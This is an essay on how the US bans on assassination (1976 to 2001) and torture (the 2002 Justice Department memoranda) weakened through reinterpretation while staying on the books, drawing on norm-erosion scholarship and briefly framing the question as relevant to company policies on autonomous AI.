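# How restraints on assassination, torture and autonomous AI weaken in practice before they are repealed

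## What a restraint is and how it can weaken while it stays on the books

In 1976 President Gerald Ford signed an executive order banning political assassination by the United States government. Presidents Carter and Reagan replaced it with their own orders, and both kept the ban. Reagan's version dropped the word "political", which widened the prohibition on paper. *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) shows that until 2001 administrations acted as though the ban tightly constrained, and perhaps ruled out, CIA operations aimed at killing a particular person. The ban was still on the books in 2014, but by then the United States had carried out roughly 390 strikes in Pakistan, 65 to 77 in Yemen and more than 1,000 in Afghanistan, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates cited in Christopher Kutz's *How Norms Die* (2014). Some strikes hit people whom officials had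 picked out by name, without any court's involvement. Others hit groups whom the operators knew only by a "signature", a pattern of behavior that looked like militancy.

The same question arises for artificial intelligence, because many of the restraints that keep companies from letting AI systems act without human approval are policies and professional habits that no court enforces. A presidential order proved weaker in practice than its text, and a company can reinterpret its own policy with far less formal process than a government needs.

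### Restraint, norm and erosion

A restraint is a rule or shared expectation that keeps an actor from doing something it can do and may have reason to do. A ban on something nobody can or wants to do restrains no one, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether it would hold under pressure. Most restraints rest on a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct by which members of a group judge and criticize one another. To distinguish norms from mere regularities, Kutz notes that "People make eye contact when talking" reports both a behavior and a standard, whereas "People blink every two seconds while talking" reports only a behavior.

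Courts can enforce some restraints. Torture, for example, is a federal crime in the United States under a statute that Congress passed to carry out the UN Convention against Torture. Informal restraints rest on policy, promise, custom or professional habit, and no court or regulator can enforce them. The assassination ban falls between the two. It is official and written, but because it is an executive order, breaking it does not generally lead to prosecution, as Kutz points out. Its force depended heavily on how officials read it and how seriously they took it, and in that respect it is closer to a company's safety policy than to a criminal statute.

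A rule is formally abandoned when those with authority over it openly end it by repeal, withdrawal or deletion. Formal abandonment has a date and usually an author. A restraint erodes when it loses influence over decisions while the rule remains in place. This can happen without any announcement, and the people involved may not think that anything has ended.

A single violation need not weaken a restraint. Theft does not erode the law against it as long as everyone still calls it theft. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, the political scientists Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that a US breach of the torture ban may even strengthen the ban, provided that Washington defends the breach as a valid exception or other states condemn it. On their account, a norm erodes when breaches become widespread and the people it binds stop calling them breaches. But Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking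 the Ban*, stress that the treaties allow no exceptions to the torture ban under any circumstances, and they count this absoluteness as part of the rule's core. Defending torture as a valid exception therefore already attacks the ban, because it denies that the ban is absolute.

Separating erosion from a justified change of rule is harder. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and people reinterpret old rules for good reasons. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give the example of gender equality, which people understood very differently forty years earlier. Defenders of a justified change normally give their reasons openly to the people the rule binds or protects, and the revised rule still forbids things that somebody would like to do. But erosion and justified change can look alike for years, because an argument about how to apply a norm can conceal a more fundamental challenge or gradually hollow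 the norm out, as Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff warn in *Contestation from within* (2024).

It is also unclear who should decide which of the two has happened. Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, observes that the officials behind harsh interrogation and drone killing denied that their actions were torture or assassination. They never claimed that either had become acceptable. A scholar who classifies these cases as erosion has therefore already rejected the officials' position. The objection is fair but narrower than it seems. Without deciding whether a drone strike on a suspected militant is an assassination, a scholar can still establish that officials before 2001 treated such killings as forbidden, or close to it, and that later officials under the same text did not. Banka and Quinn do roughly this. They describe the outcome as a substantial revision of the norm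 and a narrowing of its scope, short of total erasure, and decline to judge whether it was right.

"Erosion" here describes a change without judging it, and some restraints have eroded that few people would want back. In 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the American office that deciphered foreign embassies' messages, on the ground that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. According to Kutz, the new norm soon decayed into a practice of not getting caught.

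### Compliance and guidance

A restraint can stay on the books after it has stopped guiding decisions. For Kutz, a norm guides an agent who treats it as a reason for or against an act and gives that reason significant weight, even if other reasons win and the agent breaks the norm. Compliance alone doesn't show that a norm is guiding anyone. Kutz imagines a guest who would gladly drink and drive, but whose host has run out of alcohol. The guest complies with the norm against drunk driving only because there is nothing to drink.

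In Kutz's scheme, a person who obeys a rule only to avoid punishment is not guided by it, any more than the guest at the dry party is, though he admits the point is vexed. This complicates his own history of the torture ban. He lists the threat of prosecution first among the reasons torture disappeared from American intelligence work, ahead of training, professional pride and worry about American prisoners of war. To the extent that this threat stopped torture, the ban produced compliance without guidance, and a lawyer who could remove the threat could remove much of the restraint.

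A norm guides people most deeply when it keeps them from considering an option at all. Kutz calls such a norm a filter, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For example, a hungry person walking past a sidewalk market wonders whether to pay extra for food now or wait until getting home, but doesn't consider stealing it. The person isn't thinking about the norm against stealing, yet it shapes the choice, because someone who had never absorbed it would presumably have considered taking the food. A filter is hard to argue away because nobody is debating the option it excludes. It is also nearly invisible to historians, who work from records of the options that people did discuss.

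So talk of a norm is poor evidence of its strength. Kutz borrows an example from another philosopher, Bernard Williams, in which a business person brings up assassinating a competitor and immediately adds that it would be wrong. Nobody in a healthy firm would need to add that, however principled it sounds.

### How a norm loses its hold

For Kutz the death of a norm runs from filter to weighing, then to bare mention, and possibly to nothing. In the making of policy he associates it with four transitions:

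1. Options that were always physically possible, but that nobody used to raise, enter discussion.
2. Categorical language gives way to weighing, so that people who once said the act was out of the question now compare its costs and benefits.
3. Officials talk about the norm, and about the machinery that enforces it, mainly as obstacles to minimize or avoid.
4. Even lip service ends, and nothing in what people say would tell a newcomer that the norm had existed.

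Kutz gives the example of a very hungry person with no money who considers theft for the first time. At first, the wrongness of stealing may still count for something, weighed along with the hunger and the harm to the shopkeeper. Later, the person still knows that taking the food is theft but no longer treats that as a reason against it, and considers only whether the shopkeeper is looking.

Kutz does not claim that every norm goes through every step or that outsiders can always see the steps, and he allows that a norm can recover. Much of the sequence can happen before anyone acts, because the first three transitions are changes in what people say in meetings. None of the four transitions requires a change in the legal text.

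The political scientist Ryder McKeown describes the same decline in a model called the "norm death series". It reverses Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 "norm life cycle", in which campaigners propose a norm, a critical mass of actors accepts it, and conformity finally becomes almost automatic. McKeown starts at that last stage. As Banka and Quinn summarize the series, revisionists first quietly move policy away from compliance. A struggle follows, in public debate and inside government institutions. If the change wins wide acceptance, the old norm suffers a crisis of legitimacy and expires. In *Norm regress* (2007), the thesis behind the model, McKeown identified key members of the Bush administration as the revisionists and argued that they had made torture normal within the United States.

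McKeown focuses on the challengers and their audience, while Kutz focuses on deliberation. The two accounts are compatible. McKeown's series opens with a quiet change of policy, which presupposes Kutz's first transition because nobody can make that change without first considering the option that the old policy excluded. The accounts differ over how much open conflict to expect. In McKeown's series, the norm is defeated in a fight that its defenders might have won, whereas Kutz's four transitions could in principle happen without a fight. McKeown also holds that a public challenge leaves a norm somewhat less salient even when the defense succeeds. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann disagree, arguing that a dispute over a norm can renew people's commitment to it, and that much depends on whether the challengers dispute how the rule applies or whether it should bind at all.

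McKeown inferred the weakness of the torture norm largely from the American public's apathy. Charli Carpenter, who discussed McKeown's model on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, thought the reaction of other states was a better gauge of an international norm.

### What people say and what they do

That complaint reflects a disagreement about robustness, meaning the strength of a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that judging it requires looking at both what people say about the norm and what they do. A norm is valid mainly because people share the view that it binds them, and they can go on accepting a rule that they sometimes break. But constant violations erode that acceptance, as those who still comply lose trust that anyone else feels bound.

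Schmidt and Sikkink use four measures to assess a norm. Concordance is belief in the norm's legitimacy, which they gauge partly by treaty ratifications and the reservations, or opt-outs, that states attach to them. Third-party reactions are the criticism or sanctions that follow a breach. Compliance is behavior in line with the norm, and implementation covers the laws and institutions that give it effect. Concordance and most third-party reactions are speech, which can differ for a long time from the conduct that compliance and implementation measure. By 2000 more than 120 countries had ratified the Convention against Torture, only seven of them with reservations that could seriously undermine it, yet many states went on torturing.

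Gaps like this one lead Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, to object to describing norms as dying. They argue that norms survive even high levels of non-compliance, and that scholars who relied mainly on compliance as a measure have declared norms dead that were only changing or being replaced by others. This objection largely doesn't apply to claims of erosion, since a restraint can lose much of its influence on decisions and still exist. But their argument does mean that a count of drone strikes or prisoners cannot show erosion without evidence of how people understood what they were doing. There is no agreed way to combine these two kinds of evidence. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that assessments of norms' robustness vary widely with the concepts behind them and have often led to competing conclusions.

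### Two hard cases

A restraint holds back someone who is able to act. An actor that has kept a rule only because it never had the chance to break it has a perfect record, but the rule has not restrained it. When the chance comes and the actor takes it, observers may report that a norm has collapsed, although the norm never restrained that actor.

*How Norms Die: A Response* (2014), a reply to Kutz on the blog of *Ethics & International Affairs*, argues that torture never seemed necessary to Americans before 2001, so anyone who proposed it would have looked like a sadist, and that a norm that prevails only until a serious threat appears was not very strong. The last point is hard to deny, but American officials did have some opportunity to torture before 2001. The Clinton administration had captives who might hold valuable intelligence, and it sent many of them to allies willing to torture,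 a practice known as extraordinary rendition. The domestic ban affected what American officials would do themselves, even if it did little for the captives. There is more reason to doubt the strength of the norm against assassination. The armed drone gave presidents after 2001 a cheap and remote means of killing that their predecessors lacked, and those predecessors may have complied partly because they had no good weapon. The evidence that would settle the question comes from occasions when a killing was feasible and tempting and officials still held back, or went to great trouble to show that the rule allowed it.

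Rendition also raises the opposite problem, in which a government breaks a rule and hides the breach. Kutz reads the concealment as a sign that the norm still had force. Successive administrations wanted deniability and obtained diplomatic assurances that the allies would treat the captives decently, which would have been unnecessary if the norm were dead. Carpenter similarly distinguishes claiming that a norm does not apply from violating it and denying the violation. If McKeown is right, Carpenter suggests, activists who press a government to clarify its policy on killing terror suspects may defeat their own purpose, because a government that pretends to comply does less damage to the norm than one that openly asserts a right to kill.

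The CIA's interrogation program shows the limits of this reasoning. From late 2001 to early 2009, the agency ran a secret detention system that involved torture and held at least 119 people. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances". Government lawyers had meanwhile written opinions that in effect justified exceptions to the ban on torture, which allows none. Schmidt and Sikkink call this covert validity contestation, which means challenging a rule itself while professing loyalty to it. The norm was intact if judged by Rice's statement, but the legal opinions placed it at Kutz's third transition, with officials treating it as an obstacle.

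Both judgments can be correct, because they concern different people. Concealment is evidence that the norm still has force with the people officials are hiding the act from, but it is weak evidence about the officials' own views. Banka and Quinn specify both an actor and an audience when they adapt McKeown's model to the assassination ban. The executive branch makes the change, and it has to win over the American public, Congress and the courts. They argue that quasi-secrecy, in which officials stay silent about a forbidden practice while details leak, can help make the practice normal even to that audience, because people grow used to it before anyone in government has to defend it.

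## Narrowing a ban by interpretation: assassination, 1976 to 2001

European jurists were condemning assassination more than three centuries before President Ford signed his order. Zengel (1991), in *Assassination and the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that Alberico Gentili, writing early in the seventeenth century, condemned inciting subjects to kill their sovereign, attacking an individual enemy in secret or by treachery, and openly attacking an unarmed enemy away from the battlefield. Hugo Grotius, a generation later, was more permissive and held that a belligerent could kill an enemy anywhere, provided the killer did not betray a duty of loyalty to the victim. The political scientist Ward Thomas, in *Norms and Security*, argues that great powers prohibited political assassination because the prohibition reinforced their own position. A great power can win with armies, whereas a weak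 state or a lone conspirator can still resort to assassination. Thomas holds that a norm typically combines moral principle with historical circumstance, which Wrage, in *Norms for Assassination by Remotely Piloted Vehicle*, connects with interests of power. If that is right, the norm should weaken once a great power finds that killing individuals suits it. A dataset cited in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Assassinating Sovereigns and American Foreign Policy* (2020) lists only ten leaders assassinated by a foreign state between 1875 and 2004, though it leaves out failed attempts, including every American plot against Fidel Castro.

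### A statute sought, an order issued

The American ban on assassination came out of a scandal at home. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had run illegal operations inside the United States, and the Senate set up a committee of eleven under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate. Assassination got onto its agenda almost by accident. *Church Lessons* (Banka 2018) describes how President Ford let slip to New York Times editors over lunch that earlier administrations had plotted killings abroad. The CIA's director, William Colby, then replied "Not in this country" when a television reporter asked whether the agency had ever been involved in such plots.

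The committee found that the CIA had instructed two agents to kill Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader, and had taken part in at least eight plots against Castro between 1960 and 1965. It found less direct American involvement in killings in the Dominican Republic, South Vietnam and Chile. The White House tried to keep the report secret. Church threatened to resign, the Senate debated its release for hours but declined to decide, and the committee published the report itself.

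CIA directors had banned assassination by internal order in 1972 and 1973, but the Church Committee noted that "Administrations change, CIA directors change." Its *Recommendations* of November 1975 therefore called for a statute making it a federal crime to assassinate a foreign official, or to attempt or conspire to do so. The draft statute covered officials of governments, insurgent forces, unrecognized governments and political parties, because Lumumba had held no government office when the CIA plotted against him. It applied only to political killings, defined as those committed because of the victim's views, actions or statements. It would not apply where the United States had declared war on the victim's government or movement, or had sent forces into hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires presidents to notify Congress within 48 hours of doing so.

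Some witnesses asked what a president should do about another Hitler. The committee wrote no exception for that case. It accepted that a president has some limited constitutional power to act in a grave emergency, as Lincoln had claimed in the Civil War. But it insisted that the president then disclose the act to Congress, which could judge it and impeach the president.

Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, advised him to support legislation against assassination. Trenta's *'The Scarlet A' of Assassination* reports that Henry Kissinger called a law that would stop the president from ordering assassination "an act of insanity and national humiliation", and that Ford agreed with him. In February 1976 Ford issued an executive order that contained one sentence on assassination, and Congress never passed the statute. The wording of that sentence changed once in the next five years.

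| Order | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 11905 (1976) | Government employees | Engaging in, or conspiring in, "political assassination" |
| Carter, 12036 (1978) | Anyone the government employs or who acts on its behalf | The same, without the word "political" |
| Reagan, 12333 (1981) | As under Carter | As under Carter |

None of the three orders defines assassination. Jonathan Fredman, a CIA lawyer, writes in *Covert Action, Loss of Life, and the Prohibition on Assassination* that agency lawyers searched the Ford administration's records in the late 1980s for a written explanation of what the term covered and found nothing. He adds that everyone understood the core of the ban in 1976, which was that the president would no longer authorize the CIA to kill foreign political leaders or to support people who did. Trenta holds that the White House deliberately left the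 rest vague to avoid constraining later presidents.

Carter's order widened the ban on paper by dropping the word "political". This also removed the one word that tied the ban to the plots of the 1960s, and Fredman concedes that the limits of plain "assassination" are "not always so clear". Reagan kept Carter's sentence but narrowed a neighboring clause on indirect participation. Carter's clause barred every government agency from having others do what the order forbade, while Reagan's barred only the intelligence agencies. Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, sees this as a deliberate loophole and points out that the administration later tried a similar one in the Iran-Contra affair, arguing that a law against funding Nicaraguan rebels did not bind the staff of the National Security Council.

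### Ways of arguing with a rule

An official who wants to do what a rule seems to forbid can make several kinds of argument. In a scope argument, the official accepts that the rule is valid but denies that it applies to this kind of case, for instance by claiming that a ban on assassination does not cover guerrilla war. In a meaning argument, the official accepts that the rule applies but denies that the act is what it forbids, for instance by claiming that a man's death was not an assassination because nobody intended to kill him in particular. In a validity argument, the official claims that the rule itself is wrong or not binding.

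Deitelhoff and Zimmermann regard scope arguments as comparatively harmless, because people who dispute where a rule applies still take it seriously. Trenta disagrees, because he thinks the Reagan years show that if officials exempt enough cases from a ban, nobody needs to attack what remains. He also identifies a covert scope argument, in which officials privately try to exempt a whole field of activity from the rule and, if they fail, make the rule's terms vaguer, which lets them do much the same things.

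The first challenge to the ban under Reagan was over whether to keep it, and it failed. In 1981, while the new order was being drafted, Kenneth DeGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff wrote beside the ban in Carter's text that Reagan "doesn't have to say this". CIA officials who remembered the Church inquiry feared new scandals. A draft leaked, Congress held hearings, and the ban stayed. From then on, officials who found it inconvenient argued mostly about what it covered. The most powerful of them was William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, who sat in the cabinet and had replaced a 130-page manual on covert action with an instruction to officers to use their common sense.

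### Nicaragua and Afghanistan

In the early 1980s the CIA was supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. A CIA contractor wrote them a manual on how to "neutralize carefully selected and planned targets" such as judges, police and state security officials. When the manual became news in 1984, Reagan admitted in a debate with Walter Mondale that it violated his order, then retracted the admission. His officials falsely blamed first an overzealous freelancer and then a low-level employee whose work nobody had checked. Trenta classes this defense as a meaning argument, since it implied that the ban covered only acts over which American officials had explicit and direct control. The House Intelligence Committee accepted the defense and attributed the affair to negligence.

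In private, CIA officials claimed much more. In a secret letter to the intelligence committees, Casey took responsibility for the manual and explained the passage as guidance for guerrillas who had just occupied a town and still faced resistance. On Trenta's reading, Casey was placing guerrilla war in a third category, between war and peace, where the ban did not apply or at least needed a different interpretation. The Church Committee had recognized only war and peace. Duane Clarridge, who ran the CIA's Latin America division, told Congress in a closed briefing that his rebels had been killing Sandinista officials and that this was normal in such a conflict. He added that a killing counted as assassination only if the victim was a head of state. By that standard, the ban would have allowed the CIA's plot against Lumumba, who was out of office.

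A similar argument arose over Afghanistan in 1985. The CIA was arming the mujahideen against the Soviet army, and some of its officers wanted to supply sniper rifles for killing Soviet generals. The agency's lawyers advised that the question was one of intent, because a sniper rifle, unlike weapons with many uses, was hard to explain except as a tool of assassination. Casey reportedly answered that these were hunting rifles and that what the Afghans hunted was "their decision, not ours". The CIA delivered the rifles with cosmetic changes and passed on intelligence about the targets' movements. The quotation is weaker evidence than the deliveries, because it comes from a book by Peter Schweizer, and Trenta found little confirmation for another of Schweizer's stories about Casey.

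The Afghan case may not show erosion at all. The generals commanded an army at war, and resistance movements have always tried to kill such people. Fredman, describing the CIA's later practice, sees no violation when a group the CIA lawfully supports attacks an enemy commander during hostilities. The Church Committee's draft was stricter, with an exception only for wars in which the United States itself was fighting. Casey had failed to get his reading of guerrilla war openly adopted in 1984, but something close to it had become ordinary legal advice by the time Fredman wrote.

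### Terrorists, and then a head of state

After the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983, Oliver North of the National Security Council staff proposed that the CIA train Lebanese teams to strike at terrorists. Casey's deputy, John McMahon, objected that the White House "can't have it both ways". He said the agency would kill terrorists if the president lifted the order, but if the president kept it and the killings came out, the CIA would take the blame. Casey told the agency's general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, to "find me a legal way to do it". Sporkin's opinion argued that the ban did not apply to counterterrorism and that, in any case, only a head of state could be assassinated. Trenta takes this account from a biography of Casey. Banka and Quinn, who also rely on secondary works, say the opinion rested on self-defense.

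Directive NSDD 138, which Reagan signed in 1984, turned the idea into policy. It instructed the CIA's director to develop, with friendly services, capabilities for the "pre-emptive neutralization of anti-American terrorist groups", and to draw up a finding (the document by which a president authorizes covert action) that included "lawful measures" to "neutralize or counter" terrorist organizations and their leaders. Memoirs and later scholarship reported that objectors had got the word "neutralization" removed, but the text declassified in 2010 contains it. The word "lawful" was not much of a limit if the CIA's own counsel had already advised that killing terrorists was lawful. Officials were discussing assassination under another name. Noel Koch, the Pentagon's counterterrorism chief, recalled that the word itself was still taboo in meetings.

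On March 8, 1985, a car bomb in Beirut killed about eighty people and missed its apparent target, the Shiite cleric Mohammed Hussein Fadlallah. Trenta calls this an attempted assassination by proxy, carried out by a team that the CIA had trained and supplied with information, though he allows that some debate remains. Banka and Quinn describe a prospective contractor who acted without approval. After the bombing, Reagan rescinded the finding that had authorized the training, and Banka and Quinn count the program's cancellation as a sign that the ban still had force. They also cite his later statement that he had decided such killing was a game America "couldn't and didn't play". But Reagan may have canceled the program simply because he feared another massacre, and Banka and Quinn acknowledge that practical doubts weighed heavily in the decision.

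Sporkin had read the ban as protecting only heads of state, and the administration abandoned even that limit when it wanted to strike one. In March 1986 Secretary of State George Shultz told a White House meeting that American forces should "plaster" the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and that a better option would be to have him "put in a box". In April a bomb exploded in a Berlin discotheque, and the United States blamed Libya. Nine days later, at two in the morning, American aircraft bombed Libya. Reagan had kept the barracks compound where Gaddafi lived on the target list over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and North had delayed the operation to get fresh intelligence on Gaddafi's location. The White House had a statement ready that would have called his death a "fortuitous by-product" of self-defense. Gaddafi survived, and an official said afterward, "We were striking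 at him personally, not that he was the target."

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made two better arguments. The first was that a head of state has no legal immunity from attack while at a proper military target. The second was that the raid was self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, against a continuing pattern of attacks. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but if both are accepted, a ban on peacetime assassination prohibits little, since most rulers spend time at places with some military function and a pattern of attacks has no obvious end. Senators Robert Dole and Jeremiah Denton proposed a bill that would have openly superseded the ban and authorized the killing of heads of state involved in terrorism. The bill died in committee, but by then the administration had most of the authority it offered and had not had to defend it in a vote.

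### The Parks memorandum

Officials had made most of these arguments piecemeal and in secret. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer in the office of the Army's Judge Advocate General, brought them together publicly in the U.S. Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), a memorandum meant to guide revision of the Army's law-of-war manual. It appeared a month after a failed coup against Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. According to press reports, American officials had held back from helping the plotters because the order might make them party to an assassination if Noriega died. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Covert Operations That May Kill Foreigners*, published that October, quoted officials who denied any change of policy but conceded that the new definition would significantly expand the operations open to the government. The memorandum had taken two years to draft, so the coup did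 not prompt it, though the coup must have made its conclusions more welcome.

Parks writes that assassination generally "involves murder of a targeted individual for political purposes", and reasons that because murder is unlawful killing, a killing that the law permits cannot be an assassination. In war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants at any time and place, whatever those combatants are doing, and a sniper's shot is as lawful as an air raid. The law still forbids treacherous killing and offering a reward for killing an enemy. On this view, the American pilots who shot down Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft in 1943 did not assassinate him. Parks applies the same reasoning to guerrillas, whose civilian clothes give them no immunity. He admits that the law does not precisely define who counts as a guerrilla, and treats where to draw the line as a policy decision.

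For peacetime, Parks relies on self-defense, which in the American view covers an actual attack, an imminent one and a "continuing threat". He lists precedents to show that the practice is old, from an expedition against the Barbary pirates in 1804 and the pursuit of Pancho Villa in 1916 to the raid on Libya. People had disputed the legality of the Libya raid three years earlier, and Parks now used it as a reason for permitting other such acts. He adds that the president may order an air strike on an individual when capture is too dangerous.

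The wartime part of Parks's interpretation is orthodox, and the Church Committee had itself exempted wars that the United States was fighting. His peacetime standard loosens between his opening summary, which covers people who pose an "immediate threat", and his closing summary, which covers any organization "whose actions pose a threat to the security of the United States". He also says the order was meant to prevent "unilateral actions by individual agents or agencies". This is doubtful because, as Fredman reports, the Church Committee had found that the CIA was not acting independently but carrying out policies that cabinet-level officials had approved. Parks treats a decision by the president as part of what takes a killing outside the ban, but the committee had wanted to outlaw killing as a tool of government policy.

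If assassination is unlawful by definition, the order forbids only what the law already forbids. Sofaer, like Parks, defined it as an "unlawful killing" of particular people for political purposes, and *Time to Repeal the Assassination Ban of Executive Order 12,333* sets the two definitions side by side. Parks accepts the consequence, writing that international law would prohibit assassination even if there were no order. The Los Angeles Times reported that administrations since Ford had viewed the ban as a barrier to operations that put their targets' lives at risk, which is more than the law required. On that account, the definition narrowed the ban as those administrations had understood it, even if Ford was only reaffirming existing law. Lawyers for the CIA, the State, Justice and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the Navy and the Air Force all agreed with Parks's reading.

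### Clinton's authorities against bin Laden

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and President Clinton responded by firing about 80 cruise missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), his administration said the ban did not protect people the government had connected to terrorism. A spokesman called the group's infrastructure a justifiable target and added that such infrastructure was often "human". This extended Sofaer's argument about military targets by counting people as part of the target.

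Clinton was more cautious with the CIA. He signed a finding that authorized a covert operation to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. Later amendments added a few of bin Laden's lieutenants and permitted shooting down any aircraft in which he tried to leave Afghanistan. Richard Clarke, Clinton's counterterrorism chief, recalled that officials in the White House, the Justice Department and the CIA worried about creating a standing "hit-list" to which the government could keep adding names. Each authorization was therefore limited to a particular operation.

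CIA officials and lawyers uniformly told the 9/11 Commission that they had read these documents as instructions to capture bin Laden. They believed they could kill him only during a credible attempt to capture him. Two senior officers said they would have been "morally and practically opposed" to anything that might look like an assassination, and one of them would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden.

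At least one memorandum does not fit this testimony. Trenta reports that Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, saw its text and described it as a "kill authority" with "no euphemisms in the language". Trenta adds that other memoranda were vaguer and left the CIA confused about how far its authority went. The administration generally held that killing someone who posed an imminent threat would be self-defense and so not assassination, which is close to what Parks had written nine years earlier.

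### Constraint or empty form?

Trenta disputes Banka and Quinn's view that the ban held strongly until 2001. He concludes that by the end of the 1980s the Reagan administration had left the ban in place but with little force, but he rejects the further claim that it never constrained anyone.

Banka and Quinn rely mainly on operations that governments cancelled or hedged with conditions, and on what officials said about them afterwards. They exclude attacks on heads of state because they consider these the plainest violations and think they raise separate issues. This leaves out the Libya raid, the case in which Trenta's documents are strongest. Their account of the Lebanon plan also contains a significant error. They write that the CIA's director and his deputy both thought the plan violated the ban, but they name the director as Richard Helms, who had left the post in 1973. The director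 was Casey, who wanted the plan to go ahead. The resistance they describe at the top of the agency was largely McMahon's, and Casey overrode it.

Trenta works from papers in the Reagan library, the declassified directive, interviews and journalists' books. These sources show what officials wanted and how they argued, often in their own handwriting. They contain less about the 1990s, and he calls his treatment of the Bush and Clinton years provisional. He attributes Clinton's reluctance to kill mainly to fear of civilian casualties and criticism, and to a lack of means. That explanation does not easily account for the two officers who objected to what "might look like an assassination". Nor does it easily account for CIA director George Tenet, who argued a week before the attacks of September 11 that it would be "a terrible mistake" for someone in his position to fire an armed drone, according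 to a book by two former officials that Wrage cites. Fredman describes lawyers reviewing any operation that might lead to a death, even propaganda meant to cast doubt on an enemy commander's loyalty, because his superiors might shoot him for it. Fredman was writing as one of the agency's own lawyers, but such reviews suggest that the agency still took the ban seriously.

The testimony to the 9/11 Commission should be discounted somewhat, because after the attacks CIA officers had a strong reason to say that their instructions had tied their hands. Even so, the evidence as a whole suggests that permission to kill came well before anyone used it. Government lawyers had built the case for killing terrorists by 1989, but many of the people who would have had to do the killing acted for another decade as though the older, stricter understanding held. By then, the memory of 1975 restrained them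 more than the text of the order did. President George W. Bush, who authorized the CIA to kill al-Qaeda members within days of the attacks, later called this "a significant departure from America's policies over the past two decades". Banka and Quinn can cite that sentence, though Trenta can reply that Bush did not have to change the wording of the order.

Some of the papers that could settle how much the ban restrained officials are still secret, including Clinton's memoranda and a second Reagan directive that promised legal protection to operatives who acted against terrorists. Minutes of the meetings where officials called off operations would be the most useful, because they would show why. Banka and Quinn are right about the ban's force if officials cited it at the time, but it was already having little effect if lawyers had cleared an operation and officials stopped it for lack of good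 intelligence or a reliable weapon.

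## Redefining the forbidden act: the torture memoranda

Ford's order did not define assassination, and officials used that gap for twenty-five years. The ban on torture left them less room for interpretation. The UN Convention against Torture, which the United States ratified in 1994, defines torture, requires governments to make it a crime and allows no justification for it, including war or public emergency. Congress implemented the treaty with a statute that punishes torture committed abroad under official authority by up to twenty years in prison, or by life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress also made conspiracy to torture an offense. Less than a year later, Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that it could waterboard a prisoner without breaking this law.

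### The rule in 2001

In October 1999 the American government told the UN committee that monitors the treaty that "No exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture." In the full statement, which Parry quotes in *States of Torture*, the government also denied that an emergency or a superior's order could permit torture or lesser cruelty.

Professional culture reinforced the legal ban on torture. *How Norms Die* describes a stable culture against torture in the military and a similar one in the FBI and in police departments, where beating suspects had been fairly routine until the 1940s and 1950s. In a November 2001 poll, 66 percent of Americans said they could not envision a scenario in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects.

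The restraint on torture was weakest at the CIA, which had no authority to detain or interrogate prisoners before the September 11 attacks and so had no corps of interrogators trained to work without force. In 1989 the agency had told Congress that inhumane methods "will probably result in false answers". But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the agency did not review its past experience before it started the new program.

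The statute was also looser than the treaty. The treaty covers severe pain "intentionally inflicted". When the Senate consented to ratification, it required that the pain be "specifically intended" and limited mental torture to "prolonged mental harm" from a short list of causes, such as a threat of imminent death. Congress wrote both conditions into the statute, left out the treaty's clause that no exceptional circumstances justify torture, and, like the treaty, did not define "severe".

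### Captives outside the Geneva Conventions

The first argument was about whom the Geneva Conventions protected. In January 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose opinions bind the executive branch, advised that captured members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban were not entitled to prisoner-of-war status or to the minimum standard of humane treatment set by Common Article 3 of the conventions. In 2006 the Supreme Court rejected the office's view of Common Article 3.

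The torture statute protects anyone in official custody abroad, whatever the person's status, so the decision that the Geneva Conventions did not apply did not make torture legal. Schmidt and Sikkink explain that some people thought it did, because the Conventions protect captives absolutely from torture. But with the Conventions set aside, far more depended on how officials read the statute.

### Raising the threshold of pain

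In late March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader. It wanted to use harsher methods on him, but its lawyers were worried about prosecution. John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, drafted an answer with a junior attorney, and Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed it on August 1. The office's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002) argues that the word "torture" covers physical pain only if it is as intense as the pain of a grave injury, such as "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

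The first draft relied on dictionaries that describe severe pain as intense and hard to endure, and did not include that standard. *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), by the Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's internal ethics office, traces the standard's origin. In May, Yoo asked whether other federal laws used "severe" in this way. His colleague found several statutes on health benefits, which define a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms so acute, "including severe pain", that a sensible layperson would expect serious harm to the patient's health or organs without prompt treatment. Yoo and his colleague concluded that pain must reach the level that accompanies such harm to count as severe.

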